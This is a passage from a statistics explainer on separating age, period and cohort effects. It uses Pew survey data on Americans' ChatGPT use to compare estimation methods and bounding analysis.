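The under-30s led the over-65s by an average of 39 points across the four surveys. If the average ages of the two groups are about 24 and 75, use falls by nearly 0.8 points per year of age. A straight line fitted through all four age groups gives the same result. So α − γ is about −0.8, and α + π is about 8.4 − 0.8 = 7.6.

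Here are two sets of slopes that satisfy both sums:

| Reading | Age slope (α) | Period slope (π) | Cohort slope (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the gap is age | −0.8 | 8.4 | 0 |
| All of the gap is cohort | 0 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

Under the age reading, conditions raise everyone's use by 8.4 points a year, but getting older lowers each person's use by 0.8 points a year. Under the cohort reading, getting older has no effect, conditions add 7.6 points a year, and each new birth year starts 0.8 points above the last. Setting v to 0.8 turns the age reading into the cohort reading.

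We can check that the readings agree by starting with a 40-year-old in 2023, whose use is about 24 percent according to the fitted lines. The table shows the figures for other people, calculated by adding the changes implied by each reading to that starting value.

| Person | Age reading | Cohort reading |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 in 2023, born 2003 | 24 + 16 for age = 40 | 24 + 16 for birth year = 40 |
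| Aged 20 in 2026, born 2006 | 24 + 16 for age + 25.2 for year = 65.2 | 24 + 18.4 for birth year + 22.8 for year = 65.2 |
| Aged 43 in 2026, born 1983 | 24 − 2.4 for age + 25.2 for year = 46.8 | 24 + 22.8 for year = 46.8 |
| Aged 60 in 2026, born 1966 | 24 − 16 for age + 25.2 for year = 33.2 | 24 − 13.6 for birth year + 22.8 for year = 33.2 |

Neither reading matches Pew's percentages exactly, since real use does not follow straight lines. In each cell, though, both are off by the same amount, so the errors give no reason to prefer one over the other.

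The figures are consistent with a cohort effect in either direction. Slopes of −1.5 for age, 9.1 for period and −0.7 for cohort also fit. In that case, later-born people are less inclined to use ChatGPT than earlier cohorts were at the same age and under the same conditions, but use falls steeply enough with age to hide this difference. Fannon and Nielsen (2018), in *Age-period cohort models*, give an artificial example in which the cohort slope is 1 under one assumption and −2 under another, although both produce identical predictions.

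Some solutions are absurd. If π were zero, α would be 7.6, and a person's use would rise by 380 percentage points between the ages of 20 and 70. A forecaster can safely reject this solution, but only by using outside knowledge, because the solution fits the table as well as the others do.

A forecast doesn't always require separating the three effects. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, note that extending all the linear trends gives the same prediction however the forecaster divides the change among the effects. The predictions differ once one of the trends slows. The period trend has to slow soon, since a rise of 8.4 points a year would take the figure for 20-year-olds past 100 percent in about 2031.

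Statisticians can avoid impossible percentages by modelling the logarithm of the odds instead, as Fienberg and Mason's *Identification and Estimation of Age-Period-Cohort Models* does for yes-or-no outcomes. The same v still cancels out, because the three slopes still add up, now to the log-odds of use rather than to the percentage.

### What the bends can show

Real effects are rarely straight lines, and departures from a straight line are easier to assign to one of the three effects. Suppose use in three yearly surveys is 10, 14 and 24 percent. It rises by 4 points and then by 10, and the difference between the rises, 6 points, measures how much the trend bends. Adding a line that climbs 5 points a year gives 10, 19 and 34. The rises become 9 and 15, so the bend is still 6. Shifting the slopes by v only adds or removes straight lines, so it cannot change a bend either. Gascoigne and Smith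 (2021), in *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models*, credit the biostatistician Theodore Holford with a solution based on this fact. He split each effect into a slope and a "curvature", and estimated the curvatures separately.

Bends in the age, period and cohort effects appear in different parts of the table. If phone makers switched on a free assistant in 2027, use would jump at every age in that year. If people used AI less after leaving university, use would drop at around age 22 in every cohort. If school closures during the pandemic had changed the habits of children born around 2010, the difference would appear at older ages as they grew up. In Fannon and Nielsen's example of the financial crisis, economists cannot identify the long-run slope of the period effect on household consumption, but they can ask whether consumption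 changed more from 2008 to 2009 than from 2007 to 2008.

However, a bend does not show the shape of the whole effect. In Pew's 2026 survey, ChatGPT use falls by about 0.4 points per year of age between the two youngest groups and by about 1 point per year after that. If this bend is an age effect, then under the age reading people's use declines slowly until about 40 and then faster. Under the cohort reading, the whole curve tilts up by 0.8 points a year, so use rises until about 40 and then falls slightly. The bend is also suspect because it appears only in 2026, when Pew changed its question. In the three earlier surveys, use fell fastest between the two youngest groups.

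Four surveys give only three rises in use, and therefore two changes in the rate of growth, both of which have problems here. Averaged across the age groups, use rose by 5.5 points, then 10.3, then 9.5. After adjusting for the shorter first interval, the yearly rates are 9.4, 10.3 and 9.5 points, so growth was almost linear. The slight slowdown at the end coincides with the new wording.

Cohort bends are even harder to find in published tables. Gascoigne and Smith show that when age bands are wider than the gap between surveys, even the bends in the period and cohort effects cannot be identified. For instance, with five-year bands and yearly surveys, an analyst can add any amount to every fifth year and subtract it from every fifth cohort without changing any prediction. Pew's bands are at least 12 years wide. No two of the table's 16 cells cover exactly the same birth years, so a model with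 a separate effect for each span of birth years would reproduce the table perfectly with no age or period effect. Regrouping the individual responses by single year of age avoids this problem.

Separating the bends also depends on an assumption that the three effects simply add up, so that a given year's conditions raise use equally at every age. Pew's figures put this in doubt. The age gradient steepened from about −0.55 points per year of age in 2023 to −0.84 in 2026. A model that only adds effects together has one way to produce such a change, which is a curved cohort effect. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* explains why, by writing the curve as a square:

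(year − age)² = year² − 2 × year × age + age²

The middle term makes the difference between ages depend on the year. But to explain the change in Pew's age gradient, the curve would have to put people born 25 years before or after the middle cohort about 30 points above a straight line. Use falls fairly evenly with age in each survey, so the age effect would need a matching curve to bring them back down. It is much more plausible that new conditions reached some age groups sooner than others, in which case the effects do not simply add up. Whether the gap appears to change also depends on the scale, since it was steady in odds until 2026.

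### Larger samples, longer series and panels

A larger sample makes each percentage more precise, but it cannot separate an age effect from a cohort effect, because both explanations predict the same percentages. Psychologists face this problem with far more data than anyone has on AI. *Beyond Age and Generations* (2025) combines four series of repeated cross-sections on personality, with more than two million respondents between 2003 and 2022, and its estimates still depend on assumptions. When the researchers assumed only that personality changes with age in a certain direction, several differences that others had attributed to cohorts looked more like period effects.

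More years of surveys will not separate the straight-line parts of the age, period and cohort effects, because birth year always equals calendar year minus age. The extra years will still reveal more points where the trends change slope, and will show whether the age gap closes as today's young people get older.

A panel survey, which follows the same people over time, cannot separate the three effects. The psychologist Julia Rohrer explains in the LIFE Newsletter (2025) that following the same people holds cohort constant, but their age and the calendar year still advance together, since "it takes a year to age a year". If a panel found that people's ChatGPT use rose by 7.6 points a year, the period effect could be 7.6 points with no age effect, or 8.4 points with an age effect of −0.8. In her journal article, *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, Rohrer adds that the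 problem persists when a panel covers several cohorts, and even when researchers observe the whole population.

Rohrer illustrates this with simulated data in which she set the true slopes to 0.4 for age, −0.3 for period and 0.5 for cohort. If we follow the same people over time, the outcome rises by 0.1 a year (0.4 − 0.3). If we compare people of different ages at one time, it falls by 0.1 per year of age (0.4 − 0.5). A researcher with a panel would conclude that the outcome rises slightly with age, although the true age effect is four times as large, and a researcher with a single survey would conclude that it falls slightly.

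Published research contains the same mistake. Bell and Jones (2014), in *Current practice in the modelling of Age, Period and Cohort effects*, discuss a study of voter turnout with more than 800,000 observations of 16,000 citizens over 12 years. Its model had terms for period and cohort but not age, yet the study reported evidence of all three effects. Bell and Jones also criticise a study of body weight that left out cohort and then described successive cohorts as becoming overweight at younger ages. They are less critical of a study of volunteering that left out period, because its author argued from earlier research that cohort differences were driving the decline. A model that leaves out an effect assumes that its slope is zero, and that assumption needs to be justified.

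A panel is still useful because it lets researchers compare each person's use with that person's own earlier use, which removes lasting differences between people, such as education. In a repeated cross-section, a cohort's use may appear to rise merely because the later sample includes more graduates.

Panel data can also provide evidence that does not depend on the three slopes. Suppose two 22-year-olds in a panel both use a chatbot daily in 2026. By 2027, one has left university and stopped using it, while the other is still studying and still uses it daily. They share a birth year and answered in the same years, so no age, period or cohort slope can explain why they diverged. If many pairs show the same pattern, coursework becomes a likely cause, although people who leave university usually change their jobs, homes and friends at about the same time.

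## Statistical methods that give a single answer

Many published studies report a single set of age, period and cohort effects, even though infinitely many sets fit the same data equally well. Researchers can get a single answer only by adding an assumption. Some state and defend theirs, while others leave it to the software and may not realise they have made one.

In the straight-line version of the ChatGPT figures, use falls by 0.8 points per year of age within a survey and rises by 8.4 points a year at a fixed age. The forecast depends on how a method splits these two totals into age, period and cohort slopes. With no further change in conditions, use among today's 20-year-olds would fall by 16 points by age 40 if the gap between ages is entirely an age effect, but would stay the same if it is entirely a cohort effect.

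### Leaving out a variable

The most common approach, according to Fosse and Winship, is to leave out age, period or cohort, sometimes without saying so. The missing effect then shows up in the other two. Bell and Jones explain how this could have misled a study of body weight that left out cohort. If weight had risen only because later-born people were heavier, the study would have found a period effect that didn't exist and underestimated how much weight people gain as they age.

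Researchers who leave out cohort also assume that the cohort effect has no bends, which they can test by adding a separate term for each cohort. If the fit improves, they were wrong to leave cohort out. If it does not, the cohort slope could still be large, because age and period together can reproduce any straight line in birth year.

### Setting two groups equal

In 1973 Mason and colleagues proposed a model with a separate effect for every age group, period and cohort. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s usually made it solvable by assuming that two neighbouring groups had the same effect. In a study of tuberculosis, for example, Mason and Smith assumed this of children aged 5 to 9 and 10 to 14.

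The assumption fixes all three slopes. Suppose an analyst assumes that being 31 rather than 30 makes no difference to AI use, when it actually lowers use by half a point. The estimated age slope is then too high by half a point per year, or 25 points between the ages of 20 and 70. The cohort slope is also too high by half a point per year, and the period slope is too low by the same amount. Willard Rodgers warned in 1982 (quoted by Fosse and Winship) that such a constraint seems trivial but is "exquisitely precise".

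When trends are perfectly straight, the result depends entirely on which groups the analyst sets equal. Setting two ages equal makes the whole ChatGPT gap a cohort effect, setting two cohorts equal makes it an age effect, and setting two survey years equal gives the absurd result that a person's use rises by 380 points between ages 20 and 70. All three models fit equally well, so fit statistics cannot help the analyst choose between them. Setting several groups equal at once is safer because the data can contradict that assumption. Fosse and Winship find that researchers have often chosen their constraints arbitrarily, though they name the tuberculosis study as an exception.

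### The intrinsic estimator

Wenjiang Fu, Yang Yang, Kenneth Land and their co-authors promoted the intrinsic estimator as a general-purpose method that does not require the researcher to pick a constraint. Of all the solutions that fit the data, it selects the one with the smallest sum of squared age, period and cohort effects.

For the straight-line ChatGPT trends, with four yearly surveys of people aged 18 to 80, this rule gives slopes of about −0.43 for age, 8.03 for period and 0.37 for cohort. Nearly half of the age gap becomes a cohort effect, but nothing in the surveys supports that split. The split arises because two effects of 0.4 have a smaller sum of squares (0.32) than one effect of 0.8 (0.64).

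The result can also depend on how the researcher codes the groups. Software has to measure each group's effect from a reference point, such as the average of all groups, the first group or the last. This choice does not affect the estimated differences between groups in an ordinary regression, but it can with the intrinsic estimator, because it can change which solution has the smallest sum of squares.

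Luo (2016), in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*, written with three co-authors, reran three published analyses under each of these codings and then converted the results to a common scale. The starkest disagreement concerned Americans' vocabulary, using General Social Survey data from 1976 to 2000:

| Effects measured from | Age | Period | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all groups | Vocabulary rises, then falls from 60 | Falls slightly until 1986–90, then rises sharply | Little trend |
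| First group | Rises, then falls from the thirties | Rises throughout | Later cohorts know fewer words |
| Last group | Rises throughout | Falls sharply, then stays flat | Later cohorts know more words |

In the second analysis, of deaths among American women from 1960 to 1999, the period effect rose sharply after 1975 under the original coding but stayed flat when measured from the first group. The third, on trust in other people, was less sensitive to the coding, but an increase in trust across cohorts born between 1892 and 1942 disappeared under one coding. Luo also proved that for any solution that fits the data, there is a coding that makes the intrinsic estimator produce it. A researcher could therefore get any cohort slope by changing only the coding.

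Defenders of the intrinsic estimator point out that it gives a unique answer, that this answer varies less from sample to sample than the alternatives under the same coding, and that it is unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples. Luo replies that it is right on average about the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which may not be the true one. Yang, Land and their colleagues had also used simulated data to argue that the estimator recovers true effects better than assuming that two groups have equal effects, and they claimed that it removes the influence of coding. Luo's proof refutes the claim about coding, and a simulation can only show that a method works for effects like the simulated ones.

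Fosse and Winship suggest a variant called the orthogonal estimator for researchers who still want to use this kind of method. Its slopes do not depend on the number of groups. They see no reason to think it finds the true effects either, and recommend it only as a starting point. For ChatGPT, minimising the sum of the squares of the three slopes themselves gives 2.27 for age, 5.33 for period and 3.07 for cohort. People's use would then rise by 45 points between the ages of 20 and 40 even if conditions never changed, which is hard to believe.

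### Hierarchical models

Yang and Land's hierarchical model treats age as a smooth curve, but the effects of survey years and birth cohorts as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Statisticians use the same approach to study pupils in different schools. It pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which helps when some groups are small. The software estimates age, period and cohort effects without an error message, and some researchers have concluded that the approach overcomes the identification problem.

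*Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (Luo and Hodges, 2019) proves that when cohort is the only random effect in a model, the estimated cohort slope is exactly zero, whatever the data. The model penalises large random effects, and the software can reduce the penalty without worsening the fit by moving any straight-line cohort trend into the age and period effects. Luo and Hodges confirmed the result by computer for every combination of 3 to 30 age groups and 3 to 30 periods.

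The outcome is less predictable when both period and cohort are random effects, as in Yang and Land's model. Luo and Hodges simulated data with six age groups, five periods and ten cohorts in which only birth cohort mattered. They kept the cohort slope constant and varied the size of a bend in the cohort effect from 0 to 1, with 100 datasets at each size. With no bend, the model wrongly attributed the whole trend to age and period in all 100 datasets. It correctly found no period trend in 80 datasets when the bend was 0.4, but in only 2 when the bend was 0.6. With bends of 0.7 or more, it was right in every dataset.

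The model thus assigns the slope to one effect or another based on the bends, although only the bends can be estimated from the data. For moderate bends there are two competing solutions, and which one the software returns depends on where it starts searching. Luo and Hodges call this kind of analysis "indefensible". Bell and Jones had reached a similar view from simulations of Yang and Land's model, which showed that a model can run and fit well but give wrong results. They later found that changing the number of groups markedly changed the model's estimates from the same data.

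Results from survey data also change with the version of the model. Luo and Hodges analysed the happiness of 54,674 Americans surveyed between 1974 and 2014, using six versions. In those that treated cohort as random, older and younger cohorts differed little and Americans had become less happy in the most recent decade. In those that did not, younger cohorts were less happy and happiness had not changed over the years.

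Yang and Land justify the model by arguing that people are grouped within survey years and cohorts, so their answers are not independent. Luo and Hodges accept that it is reasonable to assume such grouping, but reply that if it were the only issue, the results would not depend so heavily on which effects the researcher makes random.

### Bayesian smoothing

Bayesian methods combine data with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. The most useful prior here, called a random walk, assumes that neighbouring groups are similar, for example that people born in 1990 resemble those born in 1991. This is more reasonable than assuming that every cohort is close to the average, but it still favours small steps between groups, and therefore shallow slopes over steep ones.

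*Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (Matsumoto, 2023) compared the random walk with a random-effects model, similar to Yang and Land's, and with ridge regression, which gives results similar to the intrinsic estimator's. Each simulated dataset had ten age groups, ten periods and 1,000 observations. The simulations covered 13 combinations of true slopes, with each slope set to 0.1, −0.1 or zero. The random walk recovered the effects well in 10 combinations, and the other two methods in 4 each.

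The methods mostly erred by underestimating the cohort trend. When only cohort mattered, with a true slope of 0.1, the random-effects model estimated a slope of about 0.001 and ridge regression about 0.023. Both penalise cohort trends more heavily than age or period trends because there are always more cohorts than ages or periods. Yang, Land and their colleagues had noted that the intrinsic estimator and the hierarchical model gave similar results for vocabulary, but this agreement is weaker support for these older methods because both flatten the cohort slope.

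The random walk's success rate also makes it look more reliable than it is. Matsumoto gave every effect that had a slope a small zigzag as well, which helped the model assign the slopes to the right effects. A real cohort effect might rise smoothly, without a zigzag to help the model. When age, period and cohort all had slopes, the random walk succeeded in only one of four combinations, the one in which use fell with age and rose with both calendar year and birth year. Many people would expect that pattern for AI. In that case, the model estimated the cohort slope at about 0.08 instead of 0.1. A forecaster with real data cannot know which combination applies.

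The table shows each method's answer for the same straight-line ChatGPT trends. The last column shows how much a person's use would change between ages 20 and 40 if conditions stayed the same.

| Method | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope | Change from 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out cohort | −0.80 | 8.40 | 0 | −16 points |
| Leave out age | 0 | 7.60 | 0.80 | None |
| Intrinsic estimator | −0.43 | 8.03 | 0.37 | −9 points |
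| Orthogonal estimator | 2.27 | 5.33 | 3.07 | +45 points |
| Hierarchical model, only cohort random | −0.80 | 8.40 | 0 | −16 points |
| Random walk | −0.22 | 7.82 | 0.58 | −4 points |

The random walk figures assume that the typical step between neighbouring groups is the same size for age, period and cohort. In practice the software estimates the step sizes from the data, so its answer would vary. Luo quotes the economists James Heckman and Richard Robb, who wrote in 1985 that the identification problem arises "because analysts want something for nothing".

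### Cohort effects as departures from the pattern

All of these methods assume that age, period and cohort effects simply add up. Luo and Hodges argue in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* that this is a mistake about what a cohort effect is. Following Ryder, they hold that cohorts come to differ when a social change affects people of different ages differently and the consequences last. A change that affects everyone equally cannot set one cohort apart. They therefore define a cohort effect as a departure from the general pattern of age and period:

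outcome = overall average + age effect + period effect + departure

Each combination of age group and survey year has its own departure from the general pattern. In a table with equal age bands and survey intervals, a cohort's departures lie along a diagonal. The analyst first tests whether the departures as a whole are larger than chance would produce, then tests each cohort's diagonal. The average along a diagonal shows whether that cohort is above or below the general pattern. The trend shows whether the difference grows, shrinks or stays the same as the cohort ages, which the additive model cannot show.

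Luo and Hodges applied the model to American women's participation in the labour force between 1990 and 2017, using more than 1.2 million survey records for white women and 181,000 for black women. White women born around 1950 to 1960 were more likely to work or look for work than their age and the year would predict, and their lead grew as they got older. Those born around 1965 to 1980 were less likely than predicted, and fell further behind with age. Fewer cohorts of black women differed from the prediction. The 1950 cohort had higher participation, but its lead did not grow significantly.

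This model gives a single answer without a hidden constraint because it defines cohort effects as departures from what age and period effects predict. Suppose each birth year starts 0.8 points above the last and keeps its lead for life. Age and period effects can reproduce that pattern perfectly, so every departure is zero and the estimated cohort effect is too. Yet this steady difference would raise AI use as younger cohorts replace older ones. Luo and Hodges anticipate the objection that they ignore linear cohort trends and reply that it relies on the additive definition of cohort effects, which they reject. Their definition is reasonable for studying how particular cohorts diverge, but a forecaster still needs to know whether the steady difference will last.

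### Did ChatGPT use rise evenly across ages?

The interaction model leaves open whether the effects are additive. If they are, ChatGPT use should have risen about equally at all ages between 2025 and 2026, but it rose by 3 percentage points among people under 30 and by 14 among those aged 30 to 49.

One possible explanation is that use among the young was already higher, so it had less room to rise. The logarithm of the odds allows for this because it has no upper limit, and a given change in it produces a smaller change in percentage points near 0 or 100 percent. The table shows the changes calculated from Pew Research Center's percentages.

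| Age | Rise in points, 2025–26 | Rise in log-odds, 2023–25 | Rise in log-odds, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 3 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| 30–49 | 14 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 50–64 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 65 and over | 9 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

From 2023 to 2025, the log-odds of use rose by similar amounts at every age, so an additive model describes those years fairly well. In the following year, the log-odds rose less than a quarter as much among under-30s as among people aged 30 to 49. If they had risen equally in both groups, use among under-30s would have reached 71 percent instead of 61 percent. The ceiling at 100 percent therefore explains about 1 point of the 11-point difference between the two groups' increases in use.

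The real ceiling might be lower, because some people will never want to use ChatGPT. If no more than 65 percent of under-30s ever would, their log-odds measured against that limit rose by 0.61 in the last year, in line with the older groups. But their rise from 2023 to 2025 would then be 2.08, more than twice that of any other group, so the additive model would fail in the earlier years instead.

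Few young people had switched from ChatGPT to other chatbots, either. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) reports that 66 percent of under-30s use a chatbot, only 5 points more than use ChatGPT. The difference is 6 points among people aged 30 to 49. Under-30s were also no more likely than that group to use Google's Gemini (30 percent, compared with 34 percent), according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

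The 2026 wording change, which could have removed former users from the count, is harder to rule out. It would account for the whole shortfall if about one in seven under-30s who had tried ChatGPT no longer used it and nobody aged 30 to 49 had stopped. Chance may also have contributed. With simple random samples of 500 people in each age group and year, a difference this large in the log-odds would arise by chance less than 2 times in 100, but weighting the samples to match the population, as pollsters do, would make the result less certain.

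Fitting a general age and period pattern to all four surveys, as in the interaction model, leaves departures for under-30s of +0.04, +0.09, +0.12 and −0.25 on the log-odds scale. About three-quarters of the birth years in that age band were the same in the first and last surveys. A lasting cohort difference would keep the same sign, but the sign of these departures reverses in the year the question changed. An additive model could explain the reversal only through curvature in the cohort effect, and a forecaster might then mistake a change in the questionnaire for a generation losing interest in AI.

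### Choosing a method for a short series

When only a few years of AI surveys are available, the interaction model is the most suitable of these methods, provided the forecaster uses it to describe the data and does not treat a lack of departures as proof that cohort doesn't matter. It works best with individual responses grouped by single year of age. Even then, Luo and Hodges advise caution about any cohort that appears in only one or two combinations of age and year. These are usually the youngest and oldest cohorts, and a forecast of AI use depends heavily on the youngest.

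A forecaster can leave out a variable or assume some groups have equal effects if they can defend the assumption with evidence from outside the survey. Bayesian smoothing can reduce noise in the bends of the estimated trends, but the slopes it estimates depend too much on the prior to base a forecast on.

Results from the intrinsic estimator and hierarchical models deserve the most distrust, especially when they show small cohort differences. Both methods tend to produce that result even when the differences are large. A forecaster who believed it would expect today's young people to give up much of their AI use as they age. Readers who have the data can check such a study by changing the coding or making a different effect random. If the cohort slope changes, the original slope came from the method, and the forecaster would do better to state a range of slopes and the assumptions behind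 it.

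## Setting limits on each effect from stated assumptions

Forecasters who can't identify a single set of age, period and cohort slopes can still work out which sets are possible. Some limits follow from arithmetic alone. Others depend on an assumption, such as that people don't use AI more as they get older, and readers who reject the assumption can see how the limits change without it.

### How much turnover could have added

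The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh developed a way to split a change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from turnover, as some people leave the population and others join it. The other comes from change among the people who stay. If newcomers and leavers each make up a share r of the group, then:

change = r × (newcomers' level now − leavers' level before) + (1 − r) × (change among those who stayed)

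Between 2023 and 2026, a quarter of the birth years in Pew's 18–29 band were replaced, while ChatGPT use in the band rose 28 points, from 33 to 61 percent. If use had stayed the same among people who remained in the band, the newcomers' use would have to exceed the leavers' by 28 ÷ 0.25 = 112 percentage points. That is impossible, because two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points.

Even in the most extreme case, where no leaver had used ChatGPT and every newcomer did, use among those who stayed would have risen from 44 to 48 percent. The true rise was surely much larger.

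Turnover matters even less for adults as a whole. According to official population and death counts, about 4.2 million Americans turn 18 each year and about 3 million adults die, out of about 265 million adults. Between the July 2023 and February 2026 surveys, people who turned 18 therefore made up about 4 percent of adults, and about 3 percent of adults died. If 61 percent of the new adults had used ChatGPT, 4 percent of those who died had used it, and everyone else had kept their 2023 habits, the share of adults who had used it would have risen from 18 to about 20 percent. Pew Research Center found that it rose to 44 percent. Even if every new adult had used ChatGPT and nobody who died ever had, the share would have reached only 22 percent. Immigration added several million more adults, too few to change the conclusion.

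The slopes estimated earlier give a similar split. ChatGPT use at a fixed age rises by 8.4 points a year, of which 7.6 come from change within cohorts and 0.8 from later-born people replacing earlier-born people.

However, the 0.8 points from turnover may not be a cohort effect. If the whole age gap is an age effect, everyone loses 0.8 points a year by getting older, and turnover only offsets this loss by replacing old people with young ones. Firebaugh's split shows that most of the recent rise happened within cohorts, but it can't show whether today's young people will keep their lead.

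Some versions of the split add a third part, an interaction, for the extra change when cohorts growing as a share of the population also change faster or slower than the rest. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* applies this version to Americans' support for laws against interracial marriage. Turnover and change within cohorts both reduced support, in proportions that varied over time, and the interaction was negligible.

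Cohort turnover is slow, but it continues even after people stop changing their opinions and habits. By 2066, every American adult under 58 will have reached adulthood since 2026. The effect of this turnover on AI use will depend on whether new cohorts keep differing from the ones they replace. *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, a study of 42 survey questions asked between 1972 and 1989, found that Americans born after the Second World War were not consistently more liberal than their predecessors. It therefore predicted that turnover would push opinion in a liberal direction less strongly than before.

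### From assumptions to limits

Fosse and Winship developed bounding analysis to find the range of slopes that fits both the data and a set of stated assumptions. It resembles the economist Charles Manski's work on partial identification, the study of how far data can narrow the possible answers when they can't determine a single one.

The analyst begins with what the surveys show without any assumptions. For straight-line trends, that means two sums, which Fosse and Winship label θ₁ and θ₂:

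θ₁ = α + π = 7.6 points a year (the change within a cohort)

θ₂ = π + γ = 8.4 points a year (the change at a fixed age)

These sums rule out half of the eight possible combinations of positive and negative slopes. The cohort slope is always 0.8 higher than the age slope, since θ₂ − θ₁ = 0.8. So if people use ChatGPT more as they age, later-born people can't be less inclined to use it. The age and period slopes can't both be negative either, because they add up to 7.6.

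The next step is to express an assumption as a limit on one slope. If the age slope α lies between a lowest value αmin and a highest value αmax, the limits on the other two follow:

π lies between θ₁ − αmax and θ₁ − αmin

γ lies between (θ₂ − θ₁) + αmin and (θ₂ − θ₁) + αmax

Similar formulas start from a limit on the period or cohort slope.

For ChatGPT, it is reasonable to assume first that getting older does not in itself raise use, because students eventually finish their coursework and older people have more settled ways of finding things out. The age slope is then zero or less, so the period slope is at least 7.6 and the cohort slope is at most 0.8. This assumption does not set an upper limit on the period slope or a lower limit on the cohort slope.

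A second assumption supplies the missing limits. Suppose later-born people are at least as inclined to use ChatGPT as earlier-born people were at the same age and under the same conditions. The cohort slope is then zero or more, the period slope is at most 8.4, and the age slope is at least −0.8. Together, the two assumptions give these ranges:

- Age slope: −0.8 to 0 points per year of age
- Period slope: 7.6 to 8.4 points per calendar year
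- Cohort slope: 0 to 0.8 points per birth year

Fosse and Winship also show how to find the limits on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the period slope, the left-hand axis the age slope, and the right-hand axis the cohort slope. For ChatGPT, an age slope of −0.8 is level with a cohort slope of 0, and an age slope of 0 is level with a cohort slope of 0.8. The solution line, which contains every set of slopes that fits the data, runs from the upper left to the lower right.

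The assumption about aging rules out age slopes above zero, and the assumption about birth year rules out cohort slopes below zero. Only a short segment of the solution line remains, between 7.6 and 8.4 on the graph's horizontal axis.

### A narrow range for period and a wide one for cohort

Under these assumptions, period effects account for 90 to 100 percent of the yearly rise in ChatGPT use at a given age. The forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that almost all of the rise since 2023 is a period effect.

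The cohort slope is much less certain than the period slope, although both ranges are 0.8 points wide. That width is small compared with a period slope of about 8 points a year, but at one end of the cohort range none of the gap between young and old is a cohort effect, and at the other end all of it is. Neither the surveys nor the two assumptions favour one end over the other.

Over several decades, the cohort slope could matter more than the period slope, which must eventually fall towards zero. If conditions then stay the same and each new cohort keeps differing from the last by the same amount, use at every age will rise by the cohort slope each year. That would add 0 to 16 points over twenty years, or 0 to 32 over forty.

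The flaws in Pew's series have little effect on the cohort range. Using the actual survey dates raises the period range to between 9.0 and 9.8 points a year but doesn't change the cohort range. Leaving out the 2026 survey, which had new wording, lowers the top of the cohort range only slightly, to about 0.75.

If sampling error made the average gap between the youngest and oldest groups 4 points too large or too small, the top of the cohort range would be wrong by almost 0.1. Fosse and Winship warn that ignoring sampling error makes the limits too narrow. They recommend bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the respondents, but this requires the individual responses.

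### Relaxing the assumptions

Both assumptions could be wrong. Starting work may raise AI use, for example if an employer provides a chatbot to people who rarely used one as students. Suppose starting work raises use by 10 points and nothing later in life lowers it. Averaged over the 50 years from age 20 to 70, that increase gives an age slope of +0.2. The period slope could then be as low as 7.4 and the cohort slope as high as 1.0.

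A larger effect of aging allows a larger cohort effect. Today's 20-year-olds use AI more than today's 60-year-olds. If people use AI more as they get older, the difference between the two birth cohorts must be greater than the observed gap, because aging narrows that gap.

The assumption about later-born people could fail if those who grow up with AI turn against it. Gallup found that anger about AI rose among Generation Z, although their use did not fall. If each later birth year could lower use by up to 0.3 points, the age slope could be as low as −1.1 and the period slope as high as 8.7.

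| Assumptions | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope | Cohort difference between people born 40 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aging does not raise use | 0 or less | 7.6 or more | 0.8 or less | 32 points or less |
| Later birth does not lower use | −0.8 or more | 8.4 or less | 0 or more | 0 or more |
| Both | −0.8 to 0 | 7.6 to 8.4 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 32 points |
| Both, but aging may raise use by up to 0.2 points a year | −0.8 to 0.2 | 7.4 to 8.4 | 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 40 points |
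| Both, but later birth may lower use by up to 0.3 points a year | −1.1 to 0 | 7.6 to 8.7 | −0.3 to 0.8 | −12 to 32 points |
| Both relaxed | −1.1 to 0.2 | 7.4 to 8.7 | −0.3 to 1.0 | −12 to 40 points |

The period slope stays between 7.4 and 8.7 in the last row, so the conclusion about the recent rise still holds. The conclusion about cohorts is weaker, because the cohort effect could now be positive or negative.

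Outside evidence can also narrow the range. If researchers could show that aging lowers use by at least 0.3 points a year, the cohort slope could be at most 0.5 points per birth year, and the cohort difference between people born 40 years apart would be at most 20 points.

Fosse and Winship also use assumptions about the shape of an effect, which rely on bends in the data. For example, a forecaster could assume that AI use does not rise at any stage of adult life, not just that it does not rise on average. The limit then depends on the two neighbouring age groups between which use falls least. In Pew's 2026 survey, these are the two youngest groups, between which use falls by about 0.4 points per year of age. If this bend comes from the age effect, the assumption halves the cohort range, because a cohort slope above 0.4 would mean that use rises with age between those groups.

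*Cross-Group Differences in Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* (Gowen, Fosse and Winship, 2023) recommends checking which part of the data sets such a limit, and whether noise or a problem in data collection could explain it. The limit of 0.4 fails this check because it depends on one comparison in the survey with the new wording. Averaged across all four surveys, use falls by at least 0.7 points per year of age between every pair of neighbouring groups, and the assumption hardly narrows the range. Pew's age bands are also too wide to show whether the bend is an age effect or a cohort effect.

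### Examples from crime and vocabulary

In one of Fosse and Winship's own examples, the first assumption left the cohort slope as uncertain as it is for ChatGPT, but a second assumption determined its direction. They used FBI data on homicide arrests of American men between 1980 and 2012. They first assumed that arrests rise with age until 20 to 24 and fall after that, a pattern known as the age-crime curve. On their scale, the period slope then had to lie between −3.2 and −0.3, but the cohort slope could be anywhere from −1.45 to 1.43, so later cohorts might have been either more or less prone to homicide than earlier ones.

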